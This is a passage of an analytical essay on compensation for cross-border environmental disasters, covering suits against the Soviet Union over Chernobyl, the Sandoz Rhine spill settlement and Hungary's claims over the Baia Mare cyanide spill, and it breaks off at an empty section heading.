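Victims who were unhappy with what their government paid, or who wanted the Soviet Union to admit responsibility, could try a civil suit. In October 1986, the German newspaper taz reported that a six-year-old was suing the Soviet Union (*Sechsjährige klagt gegen Sowjetunion*, 1986). In the best documented German suit, a private person went to court in Bonn to claim damages from the Soviet Union. English-language law reports published it as the Garden Contamination Case.

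The first difficulty was service, the formal delivery of a claim to the defendant, without which a court cannot normally hear a case. *Deutsche Rechtsprechung in völkerrechtlichen Fragen 1987* (Kokott 1988), an annual survey of German rulings on international law, records two failed attempts. On 11 February 1987 the regional court in Bonn refused to serve the claim on the Soviet ambassador. The claimant then tried service by public notice, a last resort for defendants whom a court cannot reach in the ordinary way. On 23 March the court of appeal in Cologne refused that too, as long as it was uncertain whether the German Foreign Office would pass on a request for service. The suit therefore depended on the German government, which had not brought a claim of its own.

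On 29 September 1987 the local court in Bonn considered the substance of the case and sided with the claimant on state immunity. Immunity protects what a state does as a sovereign, such as running an army or a police force, but usually not its business dealings. The court reasoned that supplying electricity is a business activity under German law and classed the Soviet power industry the same way. German courts could therefore hear claims for harm the industry had caused.

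The claimant still lost on the question of whom to sue. The court said that the failure to inform and warn other countries might well have breached international law, but that the breach would have injured West Germany as a state, so only West Germany could claim for it. For the damage itself, as an ordinary civil wrong, the court held that the proper defendant was the Chernobyl power station. Under Soviet law the station was a separate legal person, liable with its own assets for damage it caused.

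The claimant tried to hold the Soviet state liable for the damage caused by its power station. German company law sometimes makes a parent company liable for a subsidiary that it dominates or has left with too little capital, and the court was prepared to consider applying this rule to a state and its power station. But it found that the claimant had not given enough facts to support either claim. Such facts would have been hard to collect from Bonn because they concerned the internal finances of a Soviet enterprise.

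The ruling was reasonable on each point, but it left victims with little prospect of compensation. The claim over the late warning belonged to a government that had chosen not to press it, and the claim over the contamination was against an enterprise that probably couldn't pay after its reactor was destroyed. In an interstate claim, the Soviet Union would have found it much harder to avoid responsibility by citing the station's separate status, because it had built, staffed and supervised the reactor.

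### Two claims before the Austrian Supreme Court

Two lawyers in Vienna got even less far when they sought compensation from the Soviet Union. They owned a hunting ground and leased another, and the authorities banned shooting there for a time because of the fallout. The lawyers asked for 31,000 schillings for protecting the land against damage from the extra game and 7,380 for roe deer they could not shoot, a total of 38,380 schillings, then a little over $3,000. They also wanted a declaration that the Soviet Union was liable for later losses.

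The lawyers sought a trivial sum on two grounds. They argued that the Soviet Union had been careless in building and supervising the plant and had employed incompetent people, and that as owner and operator it was liable even if it was not at fault. Austrian law allowed a suit against a foreign defendant who had property in the court's district, provided that creditors could seize it. The Soviet embassy and cultural institute did not qualify, so two courts dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction.

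Austrian law allowed the Supreme Court (Oberster Gerichtshof) to assign a case to an Austrian court if the claimant could not reasonably be expected to sue abroad. In *TE OGH 1988/1/13 3Nd511/87* (1988), decided on 13 January 1988, the court refused to do so. No treaty made an Austrian judgment enforceable in the Soviet Union, and the lawyers had not shown any Soviet property in Austria that a bailiff could seize. The judges said that Austrian courts were not there to conduct long and expensive proceedings when almost everything suggested that the resulting judgment would be worthless. A lawsuit in the Soviet Union would be hard, they reasoned, but it had at least some prospect of leading to payment. The lawyers had argued that every Soviet judge would be biased against them, but the court dismissed this as mere insinuation.

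Because this settled the case, the court left the larger questions open. It noted that running a nuclear plant might count as a business, since private companies do it in some countries, or might be so dangerous that it always counts as a sovereign act. It also did not decide whether a private person could sue a foreign state directly over such an accident, or whether the plant was the right defendant, the issue on which the claimant in Bonn had just lost.

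The second Austrian claimant, who had led an Austrian women's disaster relief organisation, wanted a declaration that the Soviet Union would be liable if the radiation later made her ill. The Supreme Court turned her down in 1988 and told her, in effect, to try in the Soviet Union. Her lawyer wrote twice to the Soviet embassy in Vienna to ask which court was competent, but received no reply. He then turned to the Austrian embassy in Moscow, which consulted a well-regarded local lawyer. The local lawyer advised that the Soviet Union denied being the plant's operator and that Soviet law did not allow a suit for a mere declaration. She would have to show actual damage, its amount and its cause, and there was no liability without fault.

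She went back to the Supreme Court (Oberster Gerichtshof) with this, now naming the power station as a second defendant, and argued that it amounted to a denial of justice. The court refused again on 31 January 1989, in *TE OGH 1989/1/31 5Nd501/89* (1989). It held that she had shown only that Soviet law differed from Austrian law and that suing in the Soviet Union would be difficult, which a claimant has to accept. She had pointed out that the Soviet Union had Danube ships and motor vehicles in Austria, but the court wanted concrete evidence of property that a creditor could seize.

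The court was probably right that an Austrian declaration would have brought her no money, though its reasoning was hard on someone whose letters had gone unanswered. Her claim would also have been weak in any other court, because she was not ill and nobody could have confidently traced a later cancer to Chernobyl.

Neighbours did slightly better when they sued to prevent harm. In February 1988, the same court accepted that Austrian courts could hear landowners' suits to stop harmful emissions from abroad. *Current Legal Developments in the Field of Transboundary Pollution* (1988) identifies the case as concerning the Czechoslovak nuclear plant at Mochovce. But enforcement remained a problem, and in April 1989 the court applied the argument about worthless paper to a suit to stop Czechoslovakia from building reactors at Temelín.

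Later rulings show that property abroad against which an Austrian judgment could be enforced would have changed the result. *RS OGH 1989/1/31 5Nd501/89* (1989), a digest that Austria's Oberster Gerichtshof has kept up to date, includes a 2004 decision about a defendant based in Japan. The applicant produced a legal opinion that an Austrian judgment could be enforced in England, where the defendant had shares in companies, and the court agreed that such a judgment would not be worthless. This test therefore makes it much easier to sue a defendant with property in several countries than a state whose visible property abroad consists of embassies.

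### Aid to the Soviet Union and a new shelter

The Soviet state compensated victims at home. The Bundesregierung's *Folgen der Reaktorkatastrophe von Tschernobyl* (1990), an answer to questions in the West German parliament, repeats Soviet figures that put the cost of the accident from 1986 to 1989 at 9.2 billion roubles. This included 1.25 billion in compensation to the population and 2.94 billion for items such as housing, roads and decontamination. Private donors and organisations had given 532 million roubles through a relief fund. The figures list no payments abroad.

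By then, four years after examining whether it could claim compensation, West Germany was giving the Soviet Union aid. Its government told parliament in the same answer that it had provided or offered treatment for ten patients in a military hospital, experts, vehicles and a helicopter for measuring radiation, and a plant for removing radioactive substances from whey. The aid was small and partly humanitarian, and it went to people who had suffered far more from the accident than anyone in Germany.

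The reactor itself was the expensive part. Within months of the explosion, Soviet workers had enclosed it in a concrete and steel shell, the sarcophagus. In 1990 Soviet officials put the sarcophagus's lifespan at 30 years, but German members of parliament were already asking about reports that it was crumbling. A collapse could have thrown up radioactive dust. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, responsibility for the site passed to Ukraine, a new state with little money.

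Ukraine was also still running other reactors at Chernobyl because it needed the electricity. In December 1995 it agreed with the G7 countries and the European Commission to close the plant by 2000 in return for outside help. Donors set up the Chernobyl Shelter Fund in 1997, managed by the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which governments own. The fund raised about €1.6 billion from 45 donors, with the European Union and the United States among the largest. The EBRD added its own money, and the whole programme cost about €2.1 billion. About €1.5 billion of this went on the New Safe Confinement, a steel arch that engineers slid over the sarcophagus in November 2016, 30 years after the sarcophagus was finished. Ukraine took charge of the arch in 2019.

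After Lithuania became independent, Swedish taxpayers paid for safety improvements at its Ignalina nuclear plant. The plant had two reactors of the same basic type as Chernobyl's and was closer to Sweden, about 600 kilometres from the coast. Lithuania later agreed to close it as a condition of joining the European Union, and shut the second reactor at the end of 2009.

In terms of who bore the costs, it is largely fair to say that the victims paid the polluter. Governments whose countries had received the fallout first paid their own farmers, then paid to contain what was left of the reactor, and were reimbursed for neither. If the Soviet Union had accepted a duty to repair the harm, it would have had to pay for both.

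The description is less fair to the countries that received the money. Officials in Moscow approved and supervised the reactor while Ukraine was a Soviet republic, and Ukraine was among the countries the accident harmed most. Russia, which took over the Soviet Union's seat at the United Nations and its foreign debts, was one of the fund's donors. Lithuania had similarly inherited the Ignalina plant from the Soviet Union, and Ignalina had not contaminated Sweden.

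Unlike most victims who pay off a polluter, the donors also got something for their money. Ukraine shut down the last working reactor at Chernobyl in December 2000. The arch reduced the risk of another release, and it was designed to last a century while workers dismantled the wreck inside. Through the EBRD, donors had a say in how the fund spent its money, and a French consortium built the arch. A successful compensation claim would have covered past losses, such as spoiled lettuce, but done nothing about the sarcophagus. From the Swedish and German governments' point of view in the 1990s, prevention was the better use of a limited budget, even if it was unjust that they had to pay for it.

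But this kind of bargain rewards the state that has the dangerous plant. Ukraine could ask for money to close Chernobyl because its neighbours were afraid of it, while a government with a safe plant had nothing comparable to offer. Donors may also have to pay again if what they funded is damaged. On 14 February 2025 a drone tore a hole in the arch and started fires in its insulation that took weeks to put out. Ukraine said the drone was Russian, which Russia denied. In December 2025 the IAEA reported that the arch had lost its main safety functions, including its ability to confine radioactive material, though its load-bearing frame had no permanent damage. International donors again provided the first money for assessing the damage, through the EBRD.

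## Sandoz: how the company paid for the Rhine spill

On 1 November 1986, six months after Chernobyl, a warehouse belonging to the Swiss chemical firm Sandoz burned down at Schweizerhalle, near Basel, and water from the fire hoses carried pesticides into the Rhine. Like Chernobyl, the accident did damage in several European countries, but this time the victims could turn to a wealthy company. France, West Germany and the Netherlands, which lie downstream, could each have taken Switzerland to arbitration under a treaty it had already accepted, but none did. The claims went to Sandoz, and the company and its insurer paid.

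### The fire and the losses downstream

The fire probably started when workers using a blowtorch to shrink plastic film around a pigment, Prussian blue, set the pigment smouldering without noticing. The warehouse held about 1,250 tonnes of chemicals, two thirds of them insecticides, according to *The Rhine red, the fish dead* (2009), a review by Giger, a scientist who worked on the pollution at the time. The firefighters could have let the warehouse burn out while cooling the neighbouring buildings, but one of those buildings contained phosgene, a highly poisonous gas, so they put the fire out as fast as they could. The 10,000 to 15,000 cubic metres of water they used ran into the Rhine, mainly through a drain meant for clean cooling water.

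The firefighting water carried some 20 to 30 tonnes of pesticides into the Rhine, along with mercury compounds used to treat seed. The dye that marked the mercury compounds turned the river red. Sandoz at first said that the Rhine contained a harmless red dye, which was true but left out the pesticides and mercury.

Eels died along some 400 kilometres of river, as far as the Loreley rock near Koblenz. *The Rhine* (2016), a background paper from the International Commission for the Protection of the Rhine, gives an estimate of 150,000 dead eels on the Upper Rhine by 5 November. Waterworks stopped taking water from the river. A town of 25,000 people on the Middle Rhine got its drinking water from trucks, and breweries in Düsseldorf halted production. Dutch engineers tried to send the polluted water to the North Sea by the quickest route (Jackson, *Dutch attempt to divert Rhine pollution disaster*).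 The authorities banned fishing in the contaminated stretches for six months.

Most of these losses were fairly easy to value, but it would have been harder to prove exactly what had killed the eels. According to Giger, only one of the insecticides, endosulfan, was known to be acutely toxic at the concentrations found well downstream, and nobody had measured endosulfan in the river or knew the lethal dose for eels. In those same days another Basel company, Ciba-Geigy, was discharging wastewater that contained a herbicide, and had not reported it as the rules required. A stubborn defendant could have used both facts to dispute the cause of the deaths. But the red dye made the Sandoz water easy to trace, and samples of that water were poisonous to water fleas in the laboratory, so Sandoz could hardly have denied the connection altogether.

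Sandoz could also have argued, as the Soviet Union had, that other people's precautions had caused the losses. Giger thinks, in retrospect, that filtration through the riverbank would have removed the pesticides before they reached anyone's tap. The waterworks could not have known this in November 1986, when Sandoz was still correcting its list of what had been in the building. The company did not report the endosulfan until 18 November.

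### Had Switzerland broken a treaty?

The legal case against Switzerland was stronger in one respect than the case over Chernobyl, because it could rest on a treaty written for the Rhine, the 1976 convention on chemical pollution between the Rhine states and the European Community. *La privatización de las reclamaciones internacionales por daño transfronterizo ambiental* (García Elorrio, 2012) quotes the two articles that critics accuse Switzerland of breaking.

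Article 7 required each state to take all legislative and regulatory measures "guaranteeing" that the storage of listed substances posed no danger of pollution to the Rhine. The list included organophosphorus compounds, the main type of insecticide in the warehouse. A duty to guarantee safe storage is stricter than ordinary due diligence.

The warehouse fell far short of that description. It was originally a machinery store, 90 metres by 50, and Sandoz later put chemicals in it. It had a single dividing wall and no adequate smoke detectors or sprinklers. Those were the company's failings, but Swiss law was also inadequate. Giger writes that the country's Major Accidents Ordinance of 1991 filled a gap in the rules on storing chemicals, and that basins to catch firefighting water are now compulsory. A claimant could have argued that Switzerland had left this gap in its rules even though the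 convention required a guarantee on that point.

The missing basin was also the best link between the breach and the damage, because a large enough basin would have kept the water out of the river. The site's sewers had seals for use after an oil spill, and nobody closed them that night. But Giger says the water would have reached the Rhine even if someone had, so a claim based on the open seals would have failed on causation.

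A legal claim was risky for the claimants because their own chemical plants were probably no better. According to the ICPR, contaminated firefighting water ran into the Rhine and its tributaries before 1986 because there were no systems to retain it. If the lack of such systems breached Article 7, West Germany and France were very likely in breach as well. This would not have excused Switzerland, but a German government lawyer would have hesitated to ask a tribunal for a reading of the treaty under which plants on the German bank also fell short. British ministers had similarly hesitated over Chernobyl because of Britain's own acid rain.

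Article 11 required a state that knew of an accident seriously threatening the river to inform the commission and the states at risk "without delay". García Elorrio reports a delay of 24 hours. Germany's environment agency (UBA) writes in *Sandoz chemical spill 25 years on* that the two countries exchanged no information at all, although the fire was right at the border. On 3 November, the waterworks received their first information from Sandoz about the toxic discharge.

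The late warning looks like the easier breach to prove, but a claim for it would have been worth much less money. The polluted water took about a week to reach the Netherlands, so a day's delay can't have done the Dutch much harm. A prompt warning would have mattered more in Alsace and Baden, just below Basel, though it would not have saved the fish. The incomplete information that followed arguably did more harm than the delay, since waterworks and health authorities had to decide what to do without a reliable list of the poisons.

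### A tribunal nobody used

Switzerland had consented to arbitration by joining the convention, whereas a lack of consent had blocked claims against the Soviet Union. Under Article 15, any party could take a dispute to binding arbitration if negotiation failed. Each side would appoint an arbitrator, and the two would choose a third to preside. If Switzerland had refused to take part, the president of the European Court of Human Rights could have made the appointments.

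That makes Sandoz an unusually good test of the idea that states don't claim compensation only because no court will hear them. The affected states had a tribunal, a specific treaty duty to rely on and a source state that would almost certainly have obeyed an award, yet they did not claim. The lack of a court may explain why West Germany gave up on a claim against the Soviet Union, but not why it made none against Switzerland.

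García Elorrio lists several general reasons why governments avoid such claims, including the wish not to seem unfriendly. She also cites the French lawyer Pierre-Marie Dupuy's view that states go easy on each other because they know they may cause the next accident. On the Rhine, another accident was a real possibility. In January 1987 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe expressed alarm, in *Pollution of the Rhine*, at "numerous recent cases" in which chemicals had entered the river, some of them deliberate. At the end of the 1980s the river's alarm system was still handling almost 60 alerts a year.

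But the simplest explanation is that Sandoz was willing to pay. A government that can get its fishermen and waterworks compensated within a reasonable time has little to gain from arguing for years about Swiss fire regulations.

### What the ministers agreed

The ministers responsible for the Rhine met on 12 November 1986 and again on 19 December. Governments negotiated compensation mainly through the Rhine commission, but also at meetings of European environment ministers. García Elorrio, drawing on a 1991 study by the Dutch lawyer Hans Ulrich Jessurun d'Oliveira, reports that the governments agreed that victims should receive compensation quickly and that Sandoz and its insurer would bear the cost, under the polluter-pays principle. They also agreed that victims could claim directly from Sandoz or through their own governments, in which case Switzerland would pass the claims on to the company.

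The Swiss government acted as a go-between. It said it wanted a fair settlement for everyone involved, but it did not itself offer to take responsibility for the damage. The other governments accepted this. They said nothing about whether Switzerland had broken the convention, and their agencies did little more than forward their citizens' claims.

Ministers had negotiated how Sandoz would deal with the losses, but these remained private claims against a private company, so this was not diplomatic protection. García Elorrio calls the result a "pragmatic privatisation" of the dispute. She also mentions a minority view, which she attributes to Julio Barboza, that Switzerland also contributed to the compensation. She argues that any such contribution was ex gratia and does not change who accepted the duty to pay.

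Members of the Council of Europe's assembly, who come from national parliaments and cannot bind governments, regretted that people in neighbouring countries had not immediately received full information about the danger. They asked governments to examine international liability for such disasters and to consider a convention that would apply the polluter-pays principle "even at international level". In 1993 the Council of Europe adopted a convention on civil liability for activities dangerous to the environment, but it has never come into force.

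### The money

Sandoz received about 1,100 claims. It paid some CHF 43 million in damages in Switzerland, France, Germany and the Netherlands, according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *River Rhine washes away traces of disaster*. García Elorrio puts the total for the same four countries at more than DM 36 million, roughly CHF 30 million at the time, so the two figures may not cover the same payments. Neither account divides the money by country or type of loss, so it is hard to tell whether some groups of claimants fared better than others.

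Sandoz could easily afford either sum. CHF 43 million was about 8 per cent of its net profit for 1986 and half a per cent of its turnover, and insurers paid most of it. In early 1987 an unnamed senior official told Reuters, in *Schweizerhalle fire hit Sandoz 1986 profits*, that the final bill would be much lower than earlier comments had suggested. The company had insisted that its insurance was adequate, but it had also added substantially to its reserves. The official said this was for the "one pct" of claims that the insurance did not cover and for any "voluntary gestures" the company might want to make.

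The gestures were probably the larger item. The official said that without the fire, profits would have grown by almost 10 per cent instead of 2. On the previous year's profit of about CHF 530 million, that difference comes to roughly CHF 35 million to 40 million. One per cent of the damages eventually paid would be less than CHF 500,000. The rest of the reserve was presumably for the gestures and perhaps for cleaning up the site, where workers spent about six years removing pesticides and mercury from the soil.

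The best-known payment of this kind came in 1987, when Sandoz gave CHF 10 million for a fund to support research on the river's ecosystem. The fund matters because nobody had an ordinary claim for the harm to the river itself. Fishermen could show lost income and waterworks their extra costs, but nobody owned the wild eels or the insects and crustaceans that died on the river bed. Jung (2025), in *Transboundary Water Pollution in Private International Law*, calls such harm purely ecological damage and explains that it generally falls outside private law. Switzerland's highest court has treated compensation for it as an exception that needs an express legal basis.

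So the settlement largely failed to cover the most visible damage. The research fund may have been useful, but it was voluntary and paid for research rather than restoration. Restoration might not have cost much, since life on the river bed recovered within months as animals moved back in from upstream and from the tributaries. Giger adds that the damage was also limited because years of pollution and engineering had already driven most of the sensitive species out of the Rhine.

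### Where a French fisherman could sue

Sandoz settled the claims against it out of court, but companies settle partly because they might be sued. Victims of Rhine pollution already had an important ruling on their side from an earlier case. In the mid-1970s, a Dutch nursery business, Handelskwekerij Bier, and an environmental foundation, Reinwater, sued the French mining company Mines de Potasse d'Alsace in Rotterdam. The company was discharging waste salt into the Rhine, and Bier said the salty water was damaging its plants.

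The Rotterdam court first decided that the case belonged in France, where the salt had entered the river. The European rules of the time allowed a suit at the place "where the harmful event occurred", but it was unclear whether that meant the mine or the nursery. On appeal, the court in The Hague referred the question to the European Court of Justice, which held in November 1976 that the phrase covered both places and that the victim could choose between them.

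The Rotterdam court later ruled that the discharges were unlawful and that the company had to compensate the growers. García Elorrio notes that the court relied on the no-harm principle from the Trail Smelter award, which it applied to a private company as well as to states. She adds that none of France's neighbours on the Rhine ever brought a claim against France itself, although the company accounted for 44 per cent of the chloride in the river.

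Jung uses the Sandoz fire to show how a victim's choice of court and law works today. He imagines a fisherman from Mulhouse, in Alsace, who loses six months' income. The fisherman can sue Sandoz in Basel, where the company is based, or in Mulhouse, where he suffered the loss. In Basel, he can ask the court to apply either Swiss or French law. In Mulhouse, the court would apply French law unless he chose Swiss law.

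Claimants who sue in their home court can hope for lower costs and more sympathetic judges, according to *Cluster-Litigation in Cases of Transboundary Environmental Harm* (Nollkaemper, 2010). But the judgment may be hard to enforce in the defendant's country, and the court can deal only with damage in its own country. If a company has poisoned fish in three countries, a court in Mulhouse can award compensation only for the French losses, while a court in Basel can hear the whole case.

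The victim must also have suffered direct harm in the country where he sues. In another of Jung's examples, a German eats contaminated fish in a Mulhouse restaurant and sees a doctor at home. He can sue in Mulhouse or Basel, but not in Germany, because the harm to his health occurred in France.

Most of these options did not exist in 1986. Switzerland was outside the European convention that the court had interpreted in the salt case. An 1869 treaty between France and Switzerland still applied, and it sent a claimant to the courts of the defendant's home country, so a real fisherman from Mulhouse would have had to go to Basel. The rules he could use today came later:

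| What the fisherman can do today | Rule | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Sue a Swiss company in Mulhouse | Lugano Convention | 1992 |
| Choose Swiss or French law before a Basel court | Swiss Private International Law Act | 1989 |
| Choose Swiss law before a Mulhouse court | EU "Rome II" regulation | 2009 |
| Sue the company's liability insurer directly under Swiss law | Revised Swiss Insurance Contract Act | 2022 |

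Even so, the victims of 1986 were in a much better position than the two Austrian lawyers who tried to sue the Soviet Union. A court in Basel would have been less convenient than one in Mulhouse, but it was an ordinary working court, and Sandoz had its factories and bank accounts nearby, so the company could not expect to avoid foreign claims.

These rules don't help the fisherman sue the Swiss authorities. Jung explains that officials were exercising sovereign powers when they supervised the warehouse, so state immunity protects Switzerland from a suit in Mulhouse even if they supervised it badly. A French court could therefore examine Sandoz's conduct but not that of the Swiss inspectors. At the international level, it was up to the governments to raise the inspectors' conduct, and they had decided not to.

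### The Rhine Action Programme

The downstream states obtained Switzerland's cooperation in cleaning up the river. At their third meeting after the fire, in Strasbourg on 1 October 1987, the ministers adopted the Rhine Action Programme, which the commission had drafted. Its goals for 2000 were that salmon and other vanished species could return, that the river would still be fit to supply drinking water, and that its sediments would be cleaner. It also set targets of cutting inputs of some 40 pollutants by half and those of heavy metals by 70 per cent between 1985 and 1995.

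In 1988 the ministers added measures against accidents, such as safer storage, basins for firefighting water and better alarm centres. These addressed the faults that an arbitration under the 1976 convention would have examined. They also applied to every state on the river, whereas an arbitration award would have bound only Switzerland and whoever sued it.

The ICPR puts the cost of the programme from 1989 to 1995 at about €13 billion, of which €9 billion went on sewage treatment. That is several hundred times what Sandoz paid in damages. The comparison is a little unfair because most of the money dealt with everyday pollution from towns and factories, unrelated to the fire, but it still shows how little of the river's recovery Sandoz paid for. Public authorities and companies in all the Rhine states paid for it, including in the states whose fish had died.

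They seem to have benefited. Pollution had fallen considerably by 1992, three years before the deadline. Giger reports that alerts on the river later dropped from almost 60 a year to about 15, and the UBA says accidental pollution of the Rhine had fallen by more than 99 per cent by 2011. The salmon have recovered less well. In 2015 a record 228 passed the fish ladder at Iffezheim, north of Strasbourg, but the population still could not sustain itself, and dams kept the fish from reaching Basel.

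The diplomats deserve only part of the credit. The river commission itself says that the chemical industry had to make up for a tremendous loss of reputation, and that this gave politicians the will to spend public money and impose strict rules. Within days of the fire, about 5,000 people marched through Basel in protest.

The protesters got less from the criminal courts. According to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Chemical disaster still burns in Swiss memory*, prosecutors charged only two firefighters, over the pollution their efforts had caused, and Sandoz's management escaped responsibility. This was strange, because the firefighters had flooded the site to keep the fire away from phosgene, and had not decided what to store in a building without proper sprinklers. The case helped persuade Switzerland to change its criminal law. Since 2003, prosecutors have been able to charge a company when its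 poor organisation makes it impossible to identify who was responsible for an offence.

### A good settlement or a failure of law?

In 1989 the American lawyer Aaron Schwabach published an article on the spill with "The Failure of International Law" in its title. He repeated the charge in 2000 in *From Schweizerhalle to Baia Mare*, where he argued that the legal regime supposedly protecting the Rhine neither prevented the accident nor reduced its effects. Paying the victims afterwards does not answer this criticism. The 1976 convention had required safe storage for years, yet a Swiss company could still keep over a thousand tonnes of chemicals in a converted machinery store beside the river.

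On compensation, the record is better than Schwabach's title suggests. The convention provided for arbitration only if negotiation failed, and the negotiations produced a way to pay victims. Sandoz was solvent, and people who could prove their losses did not need to spend years in court. This was a success compared with the outcome for farmers abroad who got nothing from the Soviet Union.

But the success depended far more on Sandoz than on the law. The company was rich, insured, worried about its reputation and based in a neighbouring democracy with reliable courts. If it had gone bankrupt in 1987, the victims would have needed someone to establish that Switzerland was responsible, and their governments had done nothing to prepare that claim. The governments had not even said whether they thought the convention had been broken. They also didn't obtain a ruling on what a state must do to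 guarantee safe storage, which would have helped the next country downstream of a badly run plant. Cyanide from a Romanian gold mine later killed the fish in the Tisza, and Schwabach wrote his second article after that spill.

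## Baia Mare: Hungary's claim against a company that could not pay

On 30 January 2000 a dam failed at the Aurul gold mine in Baia Mare, in northern Romania, releasing at least 100,000 cubic metres of water containing cyanide and heavy metals. The water ran into the Somes, which crosses into Hungary, and then down the Tisza through Hungary and Yugoslavia to the Danube. Like the countries downstream of Basel in 1986, Hungary had a treaty under which it could take its neighbour to arbitration. Its foreign ministry at first promised to claim against Romania as well as the mine's Australian co-owner, but Hungary pursued only the companies, which, unlike Sandoz, could not pay.

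### How the dam failed

Aurul used sodium cyanide to dissolve the gold left in waste from older mines, and kept the used liquid in a pond behind a dam. The process was supposed to run in a closed circuit that released nothing. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Affaire Tătar c. Roumanie* (2009), a case brought by two local residents, an inquiry for the European Commission found that the pond had no emergency overflow and that the authorities had approved a design unsuited to such a wet region. It also found that Aurul's employees checked the water level only by eye. After a sudden thaw and heavy rain, weather the inquiry called difficult but not exceptional, the water either spilled over the dam or broke it.

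A monitoring station at Szolnok, in Hungary, measured cyanide in the Tisza at more than 700 times the usual level. Two million Hungarians got their drinking water from the river. About 1,240 tonnes of fish died in Hungary. The river recovered faster than people had expected. According to Czibolya's *A tiszai ciánszennyezés néhány környezeti hatása*, a Hungarian article on the spill's effects, 95 per cent of aquatic life had reappeared within three or four years. Fishing businesses had lost a great deal by then.

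Esmeralda Exploration, a small Australian company, owned half of Aurul, and the Romanian state owned most of the rest through a mining company. Sandoz had accepted that it would have to pay, but Esmeralda's chairman, Brett Montgomery, said that Hungary had "grossly exaggerated" the damage. According to Schwabach, he also suggested that a natural change in the river's saltiness or cloudiness might have killed the fish. That explanation would not have convinced a court, given cyanide readings like those at Szolnok.

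### Romania's treaty obligations

Schwabach (2000), in *The Tisza Cyanide Disaster and International Law*, worked out which treaties Romania had breached and towards whom. The two that mattered were a 1992 UN convention on cross-border rivers and lakes, and the Danube Protection Convention, in force since October 1998. Both required Romania to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent pollution that could harm its neighbours, and the Danube convention listed ore preparation as a hazardous activity.

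In Schwabach's view, Romania had breached the UN convention towards Hungary, Slovakia and Ukraine, and the Danube convention towards Hungary and Slovakia. Yugoslav officials also announced that they would seek compensation, but Yugoslavia belonged to neither treaty and could have relied only on the general duty not to cause cross-border harm. A 1958 treaty on Danube fisheries did not help Hungary because it covered none of the Hungarian waters that the cyanide had reached.

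Schwabach concludes rather quickly from the size of the damage that Romania had breached its duties. Under the due diligence standard, a claimant would have had to show what the Romanian authorities did wrong. The facts in the Tătar judgment would have provided much of the evidence. Aurul got its environmental permit on 21 December 1999, less than six weeks before the dam failed, but an expert report for the Romanian police suggests that it had been operating since June. By the end of the year it was exceeding its production capacity by 75 per cent. A 1993 study for the permit had identified dam collapse as a risk.

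Romania's deputy environment minister, Virgil Diaconu, weakened his government's position when he told the press that it had repeatedly warned the plant in writing about its equipment over the past year. He presumably wanted to blame Esmeralda, but a lawyer for Hungary could have asked why the authorities had granted the permit after all those warnings.

Hungary would have gained little by complaining about Romania's warning itself. Schwabach thought Romania had apparently met its duty to warn, although Hungary and Ukraine were both unhappy with how little it told them.

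The Danube convention also gave Hungary a way to bring a claim. Arbitration was compulsory if the two governments had not accepted the International Court of Justice for such disputes and could not settle within 12 months. If Hungary had raised a formal dispute in February 2000, it could have begun arbitration in February 2001. No state had a comparable option against the Soviet Union after Chernobyl.

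### The lawsuit in Budapest

In February 2000, Gabor Horvath of the Hungarian foreign ministry said that Hungary would use both public and private international law to claim against Romania and Esmeralda. It would not claim against Australia because the Australian state had no share in the mine.

A year later, in March 2001, the Hungarian government's lawyers demanded 29 billion forints (about $100 million) from Aurul alone and gave it 15 days to pay, according to RFE/RL's *Hungarian government demands compensation from "Aurul"*. Aurul refused to settle. RFE/RL's *Hungary files suite for cyanide leakage* (2001) reported that the government sued the company in Budapest on 27 April for 28.59 billion forints, to cover damage to tourism and the ecosystem and the restoration of polluted areas. The government also claimed A$181.7 million from Esmeralda as half-owner of the mine, according to Liability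 Risk and Insurance's *Tisza claim*. Private citizens, small businesses and local authorities had already filed their own suits, totalling $3.6 million.

Hungarian officials do not seem to have explained publicly why they dropped Romania. In *Hungary claims $100 millon over cyanide river spill* (Than, 2001), a government spokeswoman talked about Aurul's equipment and about talks with Romania on protecting the Tisza. The reasons therefore have to be inferred from the circumstances.

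Suing Aurul in Hungarian courts had some advantages. Hungary could leave aside the conduct of Romanian ministries, and Aurul could not plead state immunity, even though the Romanian state was a large shareholder. The suit was also, in a way, a claim against Romania, since any money Aurul paid would have reduced the value of the state's stake.

The suit also left out two spills in March 2000 from another Romanian mine, at Baia Borsa, which sent more than 20,000 tonnes of sludge containing heavy metals towards the Tisza. Aurul had nothing to do with those spills and could have argued that some of the metal in the riverbed came from them. The Romanian authorities were responsible for supervising both mines, so a claim against Romania could have covered all the spills and avoided much of that argument.

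### A ruling against a company without a mine

The Australian Stock Exchange suspended trading in Esmeralda's shares on 10 February 2000, when they stood at 20 Australian cents, and in mid-March the company put itself into administration, a form of insolvency proceedings. Water Power Magazine's *Hungary seeks pollution damages from Romanian mine owner* later described it as in liquidation. Even if Esmeralda had been solvent, it could have argued that shareholders are not normally liable for a company's debts. Montgomery had taken this position from the start, saying that the site belonged to Aurul, which had "extensive insurance".

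Aurul stayed in operation and restarted the plant in the summer of 2000. The Budapest court opened its hearings on 4 December 2001. Besides damages, Hungary asked the court to order Aurul to stop any activity that could harm the environment until it had the right technology. The request was reasonable, but it conflicted with the claim for damages, because a closed mine would have earned no money to pay them.

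On 18 December, two weeks after the first hearing, a new company called Transgold took over Aurul's assets. The timing looks suspicious, though it does not prove that Aurul was trying to escape the claim. In January 2006 a third company, Romaltyn Mining, took over the business. Czibolya reports that the Budapest court ruled in 2006 that Transgold, as Aurul's successor, was liable for the disaster. This was an interim judgment that left the amount of compensation to be decided later.

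After five years in court, Hungary won against Transgold, but the company had already transferred its mine. Transgold was very probably unable to pay, and Hungary does not appear to have collected anything.

The project was always too small to cover Hungary's claim of about $102 million. According to the 1993 study, it would produce about 8 tonnes of gold and 76 tonnes of silver over its life. At 2000 prices, all of that metal would have sold for roughly $85 million, before any costs. A rich parent company or a very large insurance policy could have made up the difference, but Esmeralda was not rich, and the Hungarian treasury does not seem to have received any money from whatever insurance Aurul had.

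Andrew Bartlett, an Australian senator, saw this problem at the time and wanted mining companies that work abroad to put up compulsory bonds to cover clean-ups. The environment minister answered that it was up to other countries to set their own standards. An international code on the use of cyanide in gold mining, completed in 2002, includes commitments on financial guarantees. Jung notes that the 2003 Kiev Protocol, a compensation treaty that governments negotiated because of the spill, is still not in force.

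The authorities reportedly fined Aurul only the equivalent of A$1,360, or about US$825. Romanian prosecutors dropped the criminal investigation more than once, on one occasion because they blamed the weather for the accident. A more senior prosecutor then reopened it.

### What two residents won

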